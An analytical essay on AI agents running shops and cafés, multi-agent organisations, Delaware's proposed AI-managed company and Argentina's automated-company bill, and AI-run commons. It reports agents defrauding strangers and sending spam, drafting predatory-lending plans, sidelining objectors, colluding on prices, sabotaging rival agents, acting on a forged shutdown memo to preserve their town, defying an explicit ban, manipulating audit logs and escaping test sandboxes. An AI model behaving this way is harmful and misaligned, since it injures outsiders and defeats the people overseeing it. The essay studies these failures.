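The shop also had trouble keeping track of who was in charge. During a staff vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee told Claudius, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this, confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that the colleague had won the job. The researchers easily took back control because Claudius never had final authority. In a company or country whose AI agents also counted the votes, the same mistake would be harder to reverse.

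Andon Labs then opened a store, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale. By September Luna had about $60,000 left, and an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

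In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it. It acted only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and decide whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was then too quick to recommend a replacement, choosing someone who had missed the first interview (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

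The dismissal suggests that humans still make some decisions in these businesses, although Petersson says they have no human decision-makers. Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the store and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna did much of a manager's work but did not have a manager's authority over anyone's job. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it felt almost as if he were running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

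A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm had similarly mixed results. Its manager, an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs blamed the repeat orders on the limited amount of text the model could process at once, which meant it no longer had access to records of older purchases.

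Agents with fewer limits have behaved worse. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending too many emails, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep.

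Newer models haven't yet made such businesses profitable. On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a trial in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses had lost money by the end of the 77 hours. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

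A ranking that rewards doing almost nothing is a poor test of management, and few human founders would make a profit in three days either. None of these trials gave human managers the same task and budget, so they can't show how much worse the agents are. Across the trials, the agents could usually complete a step with a clear result, such as getting a permit, but did badly at deciding what was worth selling. This fits what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say about open-ended tasks, but a lost attendance policy is a simpler problem that better memory might solve.

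### More effective and less ethical

A shop that orders too many gloves mostly harms its owner, but an automated lender's borrowers have more to fear from agents that are good at business than from agents that are bad at it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as well as one agent running on the same model. They define an "AI organization" as agents that take different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

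Shen and colleagues set 12 tasks, each with a business goal and a conflicting ethical goal. Ten went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. These ten were based on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each contained a temptation that had led a real company into trouble. AI graders scored every proposal twice, once as a consulting competition would and once against principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

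The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager split up the work and coding agents approved one another's changes. In one, the team had to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers didn't need a grader's opinion for these tasks, because they could count the false stories recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

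With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. One of the widest gaps came in a task much like the imaginary lender's work. A regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and supplied a breakdown of its most profitable customers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

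The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing to "extend customer relationships". It added a compliance plan intended to minimise regulators' attention. Shen and colleagues note in their summary that Countrywide Financial was fined $335 million for a comparable strategy of steering minority borrowers into more expensive loans.

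Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earns full marks for ethics, but this explained only about 22 percent of the gap in their scores. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the gap shrank from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the graders' original seven-point scale. They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team. These raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and agreed with the AI graders only moderately, but they also scored the single agents higher, at an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for the teams.

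### Nobody's job

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, most agents in a team saw only their own part of the problem. Agents assigned to prepare financial projections or search the web did so without asking how the proposal would affect borrowers, while agents with broader roles did raise concerns. Second, ethical limits tended to disappear when a manager didn't write them into a subtask. Agents working alone saw the whole problem and nearly always discussed the ethics. In the news task, most of them added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, which the teams hardly ever did.

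The other cause was that objections had no effect. Agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and then stopped including those colleagues in later messages. One refusal can stop an order that needs everyone's help, but here the other agents could carry on without the objector. The agent that wrote the final proposal might never see the objection. Human staff can also exclude a colleague, but that colleague may go to a journalist or a regulator, whereas these agents could reach only their email contacts.

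Reviewers did not reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. That agent had built a more balanced system, yet approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to do less because each assumes somebody else will act. They suspect that having a reviewer may make things worse by giving the other agents a reason not to do their own checks.

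This differs from the usual principal-agent problem because no agent in the consultancy needed aims of its own. Each could do exactly what its role required, and the client would still receive a plan for predatory lending.

The results depend heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores nearly closed in two settings and stayed the same in the third.

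| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the teams remained just as far behind. In the consultancy, the teams' better behaviour also cut their advantage on the business score from 0.550 to 0.062, which a profit-seeking client might not welcome. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, though one scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the news task shows that improving an agent's behaviour does not guarantee that a team will behave better.

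The organisation's structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents, some arranged as hierarchies, some around a central hub and some without ranks. Ethics depended most on the share of agents instructed to ignore it. A flat team, which looks more like a commons, therefore behaved much like one with a corporate chain of command. However, the experiment varied the number of agents, their roles and instructions, and who could email whom, but not who the members were or who could overrule the result. Those last two are the differences that separate a company from a commons.

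### Dividing information on purpose

Dividing a task can hide its ethical side, but human institutions also routinely use division as a safeguard, for example by keeping auditors separate from the people whose accounts they check. *Artificial organisations*, a 2026 study by Waites from the University of Southampton, applies this idea to AI agents. Waites argues that institutions get reliable results from unreliable people through their structure, and that teams of agents could do the same.

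The system he describes writes documents. One agent, the Composer, drafts the text. The Corroborator can read all the sources and checks whether they support each claim. The Critic cannot see the sources and judges only whether the argument is coherent and complete. The software enforces this separation, so the Critic cannot fill a gap in the text with something it has read elsewhere.

The Corroborator found fabricated material in 52 percent of drafts across 474 tasks. Feedback from the two checkers improved quality by 79 percent over an average of 4.3 rounds. When Waites set tasks that were impossible without inventing content, the system at first tried to invent it, then moved towards refusing honestly and offering alternatives, although no agent had instructions to do so.

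These findings are observational, and Waites calls for controlled experiments. The 52 percent figure shows how often the Corroborator caught a fabrication, but not how many it missed. The figures also don't compare the team with a single agent that checks its own work against the sources, which might do as well for less money.

Even so, the Southampton results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues. The consultancy divided the work but made no agent responsible for the ethical goal. Waites gave one agent the job of finding unsupported claims and the sources it needed to do so. A lender could similarly assign an agent to assess how each new loan would affect its borrowers, and show that agent the whole product. The lender would also have to prevent the other agents from excluding that agent from their discussions. Adding reviewers alone did not close the gap for Shen and colleagues.

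A study of AI agents doing scientific research suggests that the errors checkers catch depend on what they can see. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents each led a study and exchanged critiques, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. In a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour and clarity, but only 20 percent introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 89 percent of the human papers. The agents often corrected their own mistakes in public, but their exchanges did not guarantee sound work. Reviewers who read only the text missed errors in the code. One group of agents started its own journal, ran the code and data, and caught flaws that text-only reviewers had missed.

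### Business, or any divided organisation?

Most of this evidence comes from businesses, so pursuing profit, rather than dividing work, might have caused the failures. A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) helps separate these explanations. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and those favouring the right one were scattered among them, so they could succeed only by sharing what they knew and believing one another.

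A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. The agents had no reason to want the wrong answer, but they relied on the facts they all already knew, as human groups do in similar experiments. A panel of AI judges or a cabinet's AI advisers could fail in the same way, though the Mythos 5 result suggests that better models reduce the problem without eliminating it.

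Conflicting orders also cause trouble without a profit motive. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs that found and stopped their rivals' work. With two older models, most runs ended by force or were never settled, while 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Governments often give departments conflicting aims, such as encouraging lending and protecting borrowers, but human officials usually know that the other department exists.

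Agents that are meant to compete can also collude. In another of Anthropic's tests, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If lenders' agents did this with interest rates, a borrower could still leave for a competitor but would gain nothing. Being able to leave protects customers only while firms compete, so collusion weakens a protection that people rely on more in markets than in politics.

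The evidence therefore points to divided organisations in general, and profit is one of several sources of pressure. A ministry also has targets, such as cutting costs or clearing a backlog, and its agents could neglect whatever those targets leave out. The sepsis task is close to a public service, since a public hospital also has to treat patients within a budget.

### Where are the tests of government?

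None of these trials put agents in charge of a tax office, a benefits agency or a regulator. The closest is a trial by the American company Emergence AI, which set up eight simulated towns with ten agents each, according to Inc. Russia. The agents worked for a digital currency, voted, and could amend their town's constitution if 70 percent of those still active agreed. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mix of models.

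On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from their town's administrator. It warned that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. No town's agents checked the memo before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, Gemini's agents passed an act to preserve their town's heritage, and over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank. DeepSeek's agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. Claude's agents took two days to publish a correction.

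In an earlier test, the agents had also failed to act on what they knew. Agents in all seven towns that received malicious messages recognised the threat and warned others, yet some went on using the harmful material, and a few saved it as useful technical information. In the Claude town, agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. The agents kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban, before the researchers stopped them.

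These towns had elections and a constitution, but the same agents were members, staff and subjects. When the Gemini town abolished its central bank, no human lost any savings. A finance ministry makes decisions for people who are not its staff, under a law its staff did not write. A test of public administration would have to reproduce both conditions. Researchers could adapt the loan task by giving a team of agents a revenue target for fines and counting how many fines a court would overturn. They could then compare the team with a single agent and test whether a right of appeal changed how either behaved.

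Project Vend suggests also testing whether agents give in to persistent argument. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it treat customers like friends. A ministry agent with that weakness might let off whichever lender argued longest, and large lenders could have their own agents argue all day.

A ministry's mistakes could also be harder to notice than a store's. Screens inside Andon Market show its sales to the dollar, so any visitor can see that the store is struggling. If a ministry's agents fined lenders that had done nothing wrong, the ministry's revenue would rise, and only those lenders would have a clear reason to object.

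## Who answers for a company that an AI manages?

Luna managed Andon Market, but Andon Labs signed the lease and employed the clerks, so Andon Labs would have had to answer in court if something had gone badly wrong. Two bills written in 2026 would let AI agents act for companies that have few or no people. Delaware's draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which has a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager, with no board of directors and no need for employees. Argentina's bill would recognise "automated companies" that operate without staff.

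The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (text of 2 June 2026) would also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials exempt selected businesses from some of the usual rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and nobody could form an AIC outside it.

### Getting permission

The imaginary lender could not become an AIC, because the draft excludes banking and an AIC could deal only with organisations during the trial, not lend to households. But the lender could own an AIC. Suppose it wants one whose agent scores loan applicants for other lenders. All the customers would be companies, but the scores would affect people who had never heard of the AIC.

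The lender applies to a committee made up largely of officials and their appointees. The lender has to explain how the business would benefit the public, what could go wrong for customers and outsiders, and how it would wind the business down if officials stopped the test. It also lists every law, regulation and licence from which it wants an exemption. Each state agency can veto exemptions from the rules it administers, and no exemption can cover criminal law, consumer protection law or civil damages. The lender must also prove that it and the new company have enough capital, and swear that it can switch the agent off. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

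If the committee approves, the lender files a certificate that names the member, gives the company's purpose and declares that an AI agent manages it. The lender then has two years to complete the test. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the state does not endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft requires no such notice for the people whose applications the agent scores, because they are not the AIC's customers.

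### An owner above the agent

The agent runs the business and must record every action. The lender, as the company's only member, can read all its records, change the agent's training and dissolve the company at any time. If the company loses its agent, the lender has to run it and appoint another agent within 30 days. The lender would therefore hand over the work but keep final authority, as long as it understood the records well enough to know when to step in.

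An AIC must dissolve if it has no member, and one AIC may not be the member of another, so each AIC's member must be a person or an ordinary company. The draft does not clearly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owns a second AIC, although the committee could refuse such an application.

Directors of an ordinary company owe it loyalty and care. In an AIC the member owes these duties, but only the member may sue in the company's name. If the lender neglected the scoring company, the company would have a claim against the lender that only the lender could bring. Creditors would suffer most from this gap, because they lose money if the company fails. They can make the lender contribute any capital it owes, and they can ask a court to dissolve the company, but the draft gives them no direct way to enforce the duties of loyalty and care.

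### How much the owner can lose

The lender must put in cash at the start and keep the company "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It must also meet two numerical tests, in which M is a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets:

total assets > total liabilities + M

cash ≥ M

If M is $1 million and the scoring company owes $4 million, the company needs more than $5 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash. If it has $6 million in assets, the lender's stake is worth $2 million.

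Suppose a planned update to the agent has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but if the lender can lose only its $2 million stake, its expected loss is $40,000. A $300,000 safety test that halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the lender only $20,000, so a lender that cared only about profit would skip it.

Owners of ordinary companies have the same incentive, but the people who release the update there also risk their jobs, their reputations and sometimes prison. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the proposal by the law firm Fasken, notes the critics' point that none of these risks deters an AI agent.

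It is unclear whether the lender's losses are limited to its stake. One clause makes an AIC responsible for its own debts. Another protects the member from claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or acted as its agent, two arguments that claimants use against parent companies. The protection applies if the AIC had adequate capital when it acted, as the scoring company did. The lender would still be liable if it had used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or had knowingly let it act outside its stated purpose. Both exceptions are broad, because they also cover a member that should have known.

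The rule on adding capital, however, requires the member to put in more money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. After causing $50 million of harm, the scoring company would owe $54 million and hold $6 million. Read literally, the rule would make the lender pay in more than $49 million, which would leave it with little limited liability. The draft does not settle this conflict, but a court might limit the duty to the ordinary needs of the business, because otherwise the clause that makes an AIC's debts its own would have almost no effect.

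The lender could reduce its exposure by making a new subsidiary the member. The subsidiary would have to show enough capital when it applied, but creditors could collect only what it owned unless a court held the lender liable for the subsidiary's debts.

Time limits also protect the owner. When an AIC closes, it can publish a notice that bars most remaining claims after three years. A person who learned in the fourth year that a false score had kept her from getting a mortgage would be too late to claim. For claims made in time, the owner owes no more than it received when the company closed.

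### What an AI agent knows

Courts often have to decide what a defendant knew or intended. To prove fraud, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false. If the defendant is a company, that usually means finding a person who knew. An AIC may have no such person. Under section 81-103 of the draft, courts would presume that the agent and its company know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intends its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could foresee.

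If the scoring company told customers that its scores treat all neighbourhoods alike, when its agent's data would show otherwise, a customer would not have to prove that anyone had noticed. This is stricter than the usual treatment of people, since an employee who could have worked something out but didn't was careless at most. It also becomes stricter as agents improve, because a company that switched to a more capable model would count as knowing more, even if it never used the model to check. But the test for intention is what a person could foresee, so a side effect that only a very capable model could have predicted might count as known but not as intended.

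The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut either presumption, and Fasken considers their practical effect uncertain. The presumptions also apply only to the agent and the AIC, so they would help a customer win a case against the scoring company but not collect from the lender.

Much of the evidence would come from the agent itself. The records include everything the agent takes in or produces, and the lender must keep them for at least two years after the test. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence, since agents in recent incidents have manipulated audit logs. Storing the logs where the agent can't change them would help, but the June text doesn't require it.

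In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee behind the draft, says that, as a further protection, an attorney would review the logs. Fasken describes built-in limits that the agent would have to check before acting. Neither requirement appears in the June text.

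### The committee in charge

The committee that admits and suspends companies would have ten voting members. Four would serve because of the office they hold: the Secretary of State, the Chief Justice of the state Supreme Court, the Attorney General, and the chair of the AI Commission. Delaware's governor would appoint two lawyers and two AI specialists, and the Secretary would appoint two more members. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The governor also appoints the Secretary, so seven of the ten votes would depend directly or indirectly on one elected official.

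The Secretary would chair the committee and run the trial, and could suspend a company at once and order its dissolution. The Secretary would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the member is about to break the rules or do something "harmful to the interests of this State". There is a good argument for acting quickly, because an agent could do a lot of damage before a court held a hearing.

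The member can appeal, but only to the committee that the Secretary chairs. Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act normally governs how agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. The draft exempts the sandbox's rules and decisions from that act, and under it the committee's decisions to admit or remove a company are not "otherwise appealable". A constitutional claim might still reach a judge, and the Chief Justice's vote would then be awkward, because the Supreme Court has the last word on Delaware law. The same problem would arise with ordinary disputes over an AIC's business, which would go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and then on appeal to the Supreme Court.

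People outside the company would have less recourse than its owner. Someone the agent scored wrongly could sue the AIC for damages but could not appeal the decision to admit it. She also could not use a public-records request to see what the company had told the committee, because the draft exempts those records. The committee would have to publish its findings, but it could wait up to six months after the last test ended.

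A court could overturn an unlawful fine that the finance ministry's agents drafted. People would make the decisions in the Delaware trial, but this protection by the courts would be largely missing.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) is a government bill to replace the company law of 1972. Under Article 14, a company counts as automated if it operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary business. It must declare this in its statutes, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its own assets for any harm its systems cause. Article 14 does not require committee approval, minimum capital or a log of what the agents do.

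President Javier Milei promoted automated companies as "non-human corporations", but lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the bill would remove the humans. Corporate lawyers told Reuters, in a report CNA published in July, that an automated company would still need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the text sent to the Senate would have let AI agents make up the board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

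Senators whose votes the government needs objected that nobody might be answerable for an automated company. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the governing party has therefore been negotiating an amendment that would make identifiable humans responsible for each one. It is not yet clear whether those people would pay if the company's assets ran out. The original bill already required human representatives for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly on blockchain code. A separate bill on automated companies in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, has "human responsibility" in its title.

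Article 3 of the government's bill would give claimants another route. If a company's owners had used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, a court could disregard the company's separate existence and make those owners pay. The claimant would not have to prove fraudulent intent, but courts would have to apply the exception narrowly. Delaware's draft would restrict such claims for any AIC with enough capital.

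The Senate's committee on general legislation began work on the bill on 24 June and resumed its hearings in August. The bill is still in the Senate, according to iProfesional.

### A company that courts can reach

The main public case for the AIC comes from two people closely involved in it, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which builds legal rules into AI systems and leads the public-private partnership behind the project. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would run the trial. Their argument is roughly this:

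1. AI agents can already do business on their own, and a ban is unlikely to stop them.
2. Without a suitable legal form at home, such businesses will move offshore or operate anonymously, beyond the reach of any court.
3. A legal form gives claimants a company to sue and officials a company to shut down.
4. A short, supervised trial would show legislators which rules they need.

American law may already allow more than the AIC would. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that a person could form a limited liability company (LLC), bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member, leaving the program in control of a company with no human members. Other scholars doubted that courts would accept this. Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that in several states no law clearly bars an AI agent from running a company by itself.

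An AIC would be under tighter control than Bayern's company because it must have a member, capital and records. But the draft doesn't change the rules for ordinary LLCs, so someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could still put an agent in charge of one. The trial would therefore mostly attract owners who didn't mind official oversight, and it would reveal few hidden businesses, though legislators might learn something from the companies that applied.

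Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, gives a simpler reason for going ahead. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so he thinks ignoring the subject would be irresponsible, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. But he told Reuters, when discussing Argentina's bill, that removing human agency entirely would be "too wild a first step".

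David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". The critics Fasken describes deny that the only options are AICs and no regulation, because AI agents can keep working inside companies that people run. Patibanda-Sanchez has answered that the state wants to define who is liable, not shield anyone from liability.

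Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. The lender's decision to skip the safety test shows how that could happen. But if courts applied the duty to add capital literally, the lender would face almost the whole cost of the harm, which would give it good reason to pay for the test. The strength of Baker's and Burns's objection therefore depends on how courts would read that duty, which the drafters could settle with one more sentence.

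Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, is worried about more than who pays for the damage AI-run companies might do. He told WHYY that there was no overarching plan for dealing with it. Dissolving a company would not delete its AI agent, and other companies might be running copies of the same model. The Buenos Aires researchers similarly argue that controls designed for people are harder to apply to systems that can run as many copies at once.

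AI developers have also reported agents escaping from test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's sandbox subcommittee, replied that those were technical sandboxes, and that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is fair, but fire codes set standards for walls, and the June draft sets no technical standard for containing an agent. It relies on the applicant's own emergency plan and sworn statement.

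The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar worry about Argentina's bill, warning that giving AI too much power may make companies less accountable.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He asked for the state's documents by 9 November. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so Comer will lose the chair, and it is unclear whether his successor will pursue the matter.

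Delaware's legislators have not yet voted on the draft. In late October the state's AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media. The June text names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on 1 July, so a sponsor would have to introduce the bill in the next assembly, which meets in January 2027. The bill would need votes from three fifths of the members of each chamber because it includes a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC.

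### Officials in place of staff

In ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?*, a summary of their essay, the law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller argue that AI will reduce many of the costs of conflict and coordination inside a company. If algorithms replace even the board, they say, the main problem will be algorithms that break the law and harm outsiders. They therefore expect company law to become less about helping private parties organise and more "public, and regulatory".

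Armour and Eidenmüller suggest that officials could assess the controlling algorithms in advance. They also suggest making companies liable without proof of fault and requiring them to carry insurance. This would change the lender's decision about the safety test. An insurer that covered the whole $50 million would need to charge about $1 million for the risk, or about half that if the lender paid $300,000 for the test. As an alternative, Armour and Eidenmüller consider making shareholders pay unmet claims without limit, in proportion to their holdings. An AIC has only one member, so that member would pay everything. A literal reading of Delaware's duty to add capital would have nearly the same result.

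Much of the Delaware draft fits their prediction. Shareholder elections and a board have no role in a company with one member and an AI manager. Instead, officials do part of the checking by deciding who may start an AIC, how much capital it needs and when it must stop. This resembles the old practice of granting corporate charters one at a time. As under those charters, the lender has to explain how the public will gain, keep to a stated purpose and finish by a set date.

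| | Ordinary Delaware company | AIC in the June draft | Automated company in Argentina's original bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start one | Anyone who files and pays the fee | An organisation that the committee approves | Anyone who registers a company and declares it automated |
| What it may do | Any lawful business, unless its charter is narrower | Its stated purpose, which cannot be banking | Any lawful activity |
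| Who watches the manager | Directors, employees and shareholders | The member, and officials who can audit the records | The company's administrators, who may or may not have to be human |
| Who can close it | The board and shareholders, or a court | The member, the Secretary of State, the committee or a court | The owners, or a court if its main business is criminal |

The officials would do a different job from the staff they replaced. Employees see what a company is doing every day, while the Secretary sees reports and any records the office requests. An employee who objects to a hidden fee can tell a journalist, but the committee must keep companies' records confidential. The officials' one advantage over employees is the power to close the company.

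Other parts of the draft make the law less public. Applicants join the trial partly to escape regulations, and the AIC may buy insurance but doesn't have to. The summary of the agent's structure and training goes into a private agreement, and the draft doesn't require an independent assessment of the model. The state legislature asked its AI Commission to draft a bill in 2025, but a lawyer at the private law firm Richards, Layton & Finger wrote the text, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. The firm replied that practising lawyers have always helped to write Delaware's company law.

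Argentina's bill goes against the prediction more clearly. It removes the staff without giving their checks to officials, and Article 2 forbids company registries from restricting what the law allows or adding conditions to it. El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral* describes less state supervision of companies as a central aim. The Senate amendment would not reverse this, since it would make people connected with the company responsible and leave the registries as weak as before. When employees and directors disappear, legislators can assign the checks those people performed to officials or to named individuals, or let the checks lapse. Armour and Eidenmüller make a good case for official control but do not show that legislators will choose it.

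They also warn that competition between jurisdictions makes it harder for lawmakers to respond, and both bills are evidence of this. Milei's spokespeople say they want to attract automated companies to Argentina. The investor Mark Cuban has advised American governors to allow AI-run companies because the "first to market makes a killing". Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from company fees and taxes, and Fasken reports that Texas and Nevada have begun to draw companies away. The Secretary of State, who would set the minimum capital and chair the committee, has named revenue from AICs as one reason for the proposal, so the official responsible for screening out risky companies would also have a reason to admit them.

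## Can AI agents govern a shared resource for its users?

Officials can take over some of the checks that a company's staff performed, but in a commons the users do most of the governing themselves. Suppose 50 farmers share an irrigation canal, and each has an AI agent do her part in running it. The agents read the flow meters, agree on turns, report anyone who takes too much water and vote on changes to the rules. The farmers keep their water rights, but they no longer patrol the canal or go to meetings.

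In the cases Elinor Ostrom studied, users knew the resource, watched one another and expected to deal with one another for years. An AI agent with sensors could probably have better information about an irrigation canal than any farmer and monitor it day and night. The expectation of long-term dealings is harder to replace, because an agent does not lose its harvest or its neighbours' respect when the arrangement fails.

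### What users contribute

People organise a commons only if they expect to gain more than the effort costs them. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, compares D, a user's gain from new rules, with three costs: C₁ for devising and agreeing on the rules, C₂ for changing habits, and C₃ for monitoring and upkeep. A user has reason to support the change if

D > C₁ + C₂ + C₃

New rules can pass only if the benefits exceed the costs for everyone in some group large enough to adopt them. Suppose a farmer would gain $300 from better rules, but they would cost her $200 in meetings, $50 in new habits and $100 in monitoring. The total cost is $350, so she is better off with the old rules. If AI agents halved the cost of meetings and monitoring, the total would fall to $200, and she would support the change. AI could therefore help people start a commons where they are now too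 busy or too scattered to organise one.

The gain still depends on people keeping the rules, and Ostrom thought this more likely when users rely on the resource for their living, trust one another and have run something together before. Better equipment does not seem to make up for the lack of these conditions. She cites a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by the national government. Many of the government systems used modern engineering, while farmers tended to build with mud, trees and stones. Yet the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more crops, even after Lam allowed for differences in size and terrain. Farmers may have organised where it was easiest, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out. Lam's data also include nothing like a canal run by AI delegates, which would combine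 the advanced equipment of the government systems with the farmers' formal control.

### How people do in the laboratory

Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested these ideas in experiments they published together in 1994. Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could put each token into a safe activity with a fixed return or into a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put in more. If X is the total number of tokens in the shared resource, the group's gain over the safe activity is

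18X − X²/4

The group's gain is largest when its members put in 36 tokens in total, where it equals 324. But a player who puts in x tokens receives x(18 − X/4), where X is the group's total, so she does best to keep adding tokens until 18 − X/4 − x/4 = 0. If all eight players do this, X = 8x and each puts in 8 tokens. The total is then 64 and the group gains only 128, just over 39 percent of the maximum.

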